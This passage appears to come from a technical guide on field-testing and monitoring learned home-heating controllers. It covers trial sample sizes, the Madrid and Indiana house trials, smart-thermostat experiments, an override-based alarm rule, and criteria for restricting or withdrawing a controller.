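The fallback in the fourth stage should be simple, such as a fixed timetable stored in the thermostat, and should take over if the connection fails or a resident presses a button. It will probably be used regularly. In the month-long Indiana test, outside services or measuring equipment failed five times, which stopped the learned controller for about seven days in total.

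### Counting people, not evenings

Suppose a controller fails with a share f of people. The chance that a trial with n people includes no failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect trial at 95% confidence:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| People tested without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
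| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A single failure among 30 people raises the limit from 10% to about 15%.

Running a trial for longer does not make up for having few households. If one household in five cannot tolerate the controller's setbacks, there is a 17% chance that a trial of eight households will include none of them, however many evenings it lasts. With 25 demand-response events per household, the trial provides 200 events, and putting n = 200 into the formula gives 1.5%, but this figure does not account for the risk of missing such households. People who share a thermostat experience the same setbacks, so for heating the household counts as one person.

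The formula assumes that the participants are a random sample of future users. Volunteers are probably more patient with new technology than most people, so the true limit for customers in general may be higher.

### Underfloor heating in an occupied home

Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues tested a learned controller in the Madrid house from 24 March to 5 April 2026, while the residents were living there (*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, 2026). Every half hour, the controller set the temperature of the water from the heat pump and opened or closed the valves for seven zones. It had trained on 200 simulated heating seasons in a detailed model of the house and did not learn further during the test.

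The researchers report that temperatures strayed only slightly from the ranges the residents had chosen, with brief peaks less than 1 °C above the range in a bathroom and dressing area. They also write that rooms frequently approached or exceeded the upper limit, mainly because the sun kept warming them after the valves had closed.

In simulation, the same controller let one bedroom fall up to 2 °C below its lower limit during the coldest months. The real test took place in mild spring weather, so it could not answer the most important question, which is whether the real bedroom would get as cold in those months.

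The test in the real house also had no baseline comparison. Underfloor heating responds so slowly that if controllers were switched during a short test, heat from one controller's period would carry over into the next. Manjavacas and colleagues write that they had thoroughly validated the savings against traditional controllers in simulation, but their reported results from the model of the house compare only learning algorithms with each other.

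The simulation also left out the repeated adjustments that residents may make when a room is slow to warm up. The researchers had explained the delay to the residents but found it hard to get them to follow advice consistently. In training, each zone has a 5% chance of a new setpoint between 19 and 21 °C at every half-hour step, or about 2.4 changes a day. These changes are random, so no simulated resident turns the heating up a second time because the room is still cold.

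It is hard to tell how much this mattered, because the researchers do not give the number of adjustments and the residents kept their temperature ranges constant for most of the 13 days. The setpoint also had little influence on the controller's decisions in the researchers' simulation analysis. They attribute this to the setpoint staying constant in that simulation, so it remains unclear how well the controller would respond to a real override.

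Showers also produced humidity readings unlike those in training, because moisture spread through open bathroom doors. Manjavacas and colleagues extended their model to include sudden releases of moisture and their spread to neighbouring rooms. They also changed the simulated outdoor humidity and sunlight to match the house better, which improved the controller's performance.

Correcting the simulator was sensible, but it meant the house was no longer a held-out test. The result shows that a controller can work in a home whose data helped shape its training. Another household may have habits that the simulator doesn't include.

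### Two controllers in one Indiana house

The Indiana test did include a baseline. Mulayim and colleagues compared their reinforcement learning controller with model predictive control and with ordinary operation in the same occupied house. Ordinary operation and predictive control alternated during the winter of 2022–23. The learned controller ran from 23 January to 23 February 2025. After the researchers removed days with missing data or less than 20 hours of operation, 65 days of ordinary operation and 23 days with each of the other controllers remained:

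| | Ordinary operation | Predictive control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Energy saved, adjusted for outdoor temperature | – | 18.1% (4.4–30.9%) | 20.9% (2.6–38.3%) |
| Energy saved, adjusted for indoor temperature too | – | 11.3% (7.3–15.2%) | 8.0% (4.1–11.9%) |
| Predicted percentage dissatisfied | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

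The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. Neither measure of savings shows a statistically significant difference between the two advanced controllers.

More than half of the learned controller's saving disappears after adjusting for indoor temperature. The residents had asked for an average of 19.5 °C but got 18.3 °C, and any thermostat can save energy by keeping people colder than they want. The remaining 8% comes from running the equipment more efficiently, partly by using less of the expensive backup heating. The predicted dissatisfaction adds little evidence about comfort because the researchers held clothing and activity constant, so it depends only on the temperature.

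Residents could fill in a voluntary survey whenever they felt uncomfortable, so they may have been uncomfortable under the learned controller more often than their three complaints suggest.

The two-year gap is also a weakness, because the savings estimates account for the weather but not for changes in the residents' habits between the winters. The confidence intervals describe variation between days in one house, so they do not show what would happen in another house.

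Testing controllers in more houses would be expensive. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that installing their learned controller in another house would take six engineer-days, compared with nine for predictive control. At their estimate of more than $1,000 per engineer-day, a trial in 30 homes would take 180 engineer-days and cost over $180,000. They expect commercial software to reduce this considerably, but the cost probably helps explain why researchers so often test only one home.

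### Alternating or randomising

Comparing the same household with and without the controller removes many differences between homes. The designer can divide the winter into week-long blocks, choose at random which controller runs in each, and exclude data from the first day or two of each block, while the building settles. This design would suit even underfloor heating if the trial lasted long enough. Excluding those days does not remove effects on people, because a resident who had a cold week with one controller may be quicker to override the next.

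Randomly assigning each household to one controller avoids that problem but requires more homes. In either design, adding homes usually helps more than adding days. Suppose the true saving has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between households, and the difference between paired days in the same home has a standard deviation of 30 points. With 10 homes and 30 pairs of days in each, the margin of error for the average saving is about 7.1 points. Doubling the days reduces it to 6.6, while doubling the homes reduces it to 5.0.

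Khabbazi and colleagues judged that 71% of field demonstrations of reinforcement learning and predictive control used methods that may give unreliable estimates. In the other demonstrations, cost savings averaged 16% in homes and 13% in commercial buildings.

A common mistake when testing a controller in a few rooms is to count only the energy those rooms use. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, explain that a cooler room draws heat from the rooms around it, which then need more heating. They simulated five cold days in a building where an advanced controller ran a quarter of the floor area. The controlled area cost $1.83, or 18%, less to heat, but the rest of the building cost $1.21 more. The true saving was $0.62, about 1.5% of the whole building's cost.

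For slowly changing prices, the overestimate divided by the true saving is

(heat flow to neighbouring rooms per degree) / (heat flow to the outdoors per degree)

In this building the ratio is 90 / 45 = 2, so the true saving is about a third of the apparent one. For a room with no outside walls, floor or roof, none of the apparent saving is real. Khabbazi and Kircher cite 80 papers on commercial field tests. In 46 of them, the test controlled only part of a building, and none of those 46 explicitly accounted for this heat flow when reporting savings. A trial in one bedroom could also leave the family in the next room slightly colder without recording their reaction, so the designer should measure energy and comfort throughout the home.

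### What households did with smart thermostats

The largest experiments on how people use new heating controls tested ordinary smart thermostats, not reinforcement learning. They are still useful here because they compare what engineers expected with what households did.

In *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (2022), Brandon, Clapp and colleagues randomly assigned 1,385 volunteer households in California to receive a free smart thermostat or keep their old one. Engineering estimates of the savings for such homes were 1.3% of electricity and 4.0% of gas. Over 18 months, the measured effects were a 0.09% fall in electricity use and a 1.7% rise in gas use, neither distinguishable from zero.

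The evidence against the gas prediction is strong. The 95% confidence interval runs from a saving of about 2% to an increase of almost 6%, which excludes the predicted 4% saving. The electricity result is less clear. Brandon and colleagues write that their most detailed estimate rules out the predicted 1.3% saving, but the figures in their table give an interval from a saving of almost 4% to an increase of almost 4%, and the prediction is well within that range. The margin of error is this wide, despite more than 16 million energy readings, because the researchers correctly treated readings from the same household as related.

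They also kept every household in its assigned group. Only 73% of those offered the thermostat got a working one, and leaving out the rest could have made the groups differ in other ways. A trial of a learned controller should likewise keep households in their assigned groups even if they refuse installation or switch the controller off.

Records from 372 of the thermostats suggest why the savings did not appear. The median programmed temperatures were close to official energy-saving advice, but residents overrode them 1.7 times a day on average, usually to settings that used more energy. Northern California households that programmed more setpoints than the median used about 8% less gas than the control group. These households may differ from others in many ways, so this does not prove that programming saves gas. Households with few overrides did not use significantly less gas than the control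 group, so the evidence that overrides cancelled the savings is only suggestive.

Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*, found that residents interfered much less with automatic setbacks. Their experiment covered 2,133 ecobee thermostats in Ontario in the summer of 2019. Ecobee encouraged 1,319 randomly chosen owners to activate software that could raise the cooling setpoint when electricity was expensive, and 367 did. The software cut air-conditioner running time in the most expensive hours by about 44 minutes, or 88%. Residents overrode their thermostats in those hours on only about 5% of summer days, and few switched the software off.

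The two override rates are not directly comparable, because Blonz and colleagues counted only weekday overrides between 11 am and 5 pm, when many people are out. Discomfort rose mainly in the third of homes where people were usually in during the day. The experiments also tested different things. The California residents chose their own schedules and mostly paid prices that did not vary by time of day, while the Ontario software changed the setpoint for people who could save money by accepting it. A learned heating controller is closer to the Ontario software, so its savings will not necessarily disappear, but the California result shows that the designer has to measure them with residents free to intervene.

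### A monitoring rule for overrides

A controller that passes every test can still end up in a household unlike any in the trials, so monitoring has to continue after installation. Suppose the user model predicts that a household will override 10% of events, or 2.5 out of 25 on average. If the model is right, the chance of seven or more overrides in 25 events is about 1%, so the seventh override should trigger a review as soon as it happens, even if fewer than 25 events have passed.

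The threshold depends on the predicted rate:

| Predicted override rate | Review at this many in 25 events | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting a true rate of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 0.7% | 99% |
| 10% | 7 | 1% | 93% |
| 15% | 9 | 0.8% | 73% |
| 20% | 11 | 0.6% | 41% |

The patient occupant overrides a 2 °C setback 10% of the time, and the quick occupant overrides it 40% of the time. The rule will therefore usually detect a quick occupant whom the controller has mistaken for a patient one. It is much worse at detecting small errors. If the true rate is 20% instead of 10%, seven or more overrides occur only 22% of the time.

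The prediction has to allow for the weather. In Ontario, residents overrode their thermostats on 2.8% of days that stayed below 70 °F (21 °C) and on more than 6% of days above 80 °F (27 °C). Overrides of a heating controller should likewise be more common on very cold evenings. The designer can calculate a separate override probability for each event, then simulate the season many times to find the number of overrides exceeded in only 1% of simulations.

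A company with 1,000 homes should expect about ten false alarms per 25 events even if its model is perfect. If 70 homes trigger a review, something is wrong, even if the average override rate is still 10%. This would happen, for instance, if half the households overrode 2% of events and the other half 18%.

The designer can learn little from the rule about households that never override. Even with a true override rate of 10%, a household has a 7% chance of going through 25 events without an override, so the designer still needs random checks to find people who have given up on the thermostat. A reported health problem or a room below the safety limit should trigger the fallback immediately, regardless of the count.

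### Finding out what went wrong

Too many overrides do not prove that the user model is wrong. The room may have been colder than the controller thought. The designer can check the possible causes in this order:

| Finding | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The thermostat's setpoint differs from the command, and nobody overrode it | A lost connection or failed command |
| A second thermometer disagrees with the thermostat | A faulty or badly placed sensor |
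| The thermometers agree, but the room is colder than predicted for the weather and the heating used | The building model, a heating fault or an open window |
| The temperatures match the predictions, but overrides are too frequent | The user model |

The Quebec curves illustrate the last two checks. For an Average occupant in the morning or evening, they give an override probability of 15% per hour at 19 °C and 32% at 18 °C. Suppose the building model predicts a room temperature of 19 °C during one-hour events, but the occupant overrides about a third of them. If reliable thermometers show that the room was actually at 18 °C, the user model was right for that temperature and the building model needs correcting. If the room was at 19 °C, the user model was wrong.

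The second thermometer matters because a sensor that reads 1 °C too high produces the same records as an impatient occupant. Sensor placement can have a similar effect. In Indiana, the controllers used the air temperature in the return duct, but the thermostat used its own sensor elsewhere and often stopped the heating early.

Some faults belong to more than one category. The humidity readings in Madrid came from something the residents did, although the readings looked like an error in the building model. The number of affected homes can also help identify the cause. A sudden rise in overrides in one home suggests a local fault or a change in the household, whereas a rise in many homes on the same day suggests a software update, a failed data service or unusual weather.

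### When to retrain, restrict or withdraw the controller

Restricting the controller should come first because it protects the residents while the designer looks for the cause. Limiting setbacks to 1 °C keeps the average return positive with both the patient and the quick occupant, and loses at most 1.15 points per event if the alarm was false.

A broken sensor calls for repair rather than retraining, because a controller trained on its records could learn to treat a false temperature as normal. If one household is merely less patient than expected, a controller that infers preferences online may adapt without retraining. Otherwise, the 1 °C limit can stay in place.

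Retraining makes sense when the same error in the user or building model appears in many homes, or when residents behave in ways the simulator cannot produce, such as making repeated adjustments while a slow-heating floor warms up. The designer should correct the model with data from some homes and test it on others. The new controller then has to repeat the test stages, because a change that helps impatient households may harm others.

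The designer should withdraw the controller and return the home to its fallback if a room falls below the safety limit because of the controller's decisions, if overrides remain too frequent with 1 °C setbacks, or if nobody can find the cause of the alarm. The designer should also withdraw it if a fair comparison shows no benefit over the ordinary timetable. Residents should be able to withdraw it at any time, and the designer should count each household that does so as a failure of the controller, even if the home's temperature records look normal.
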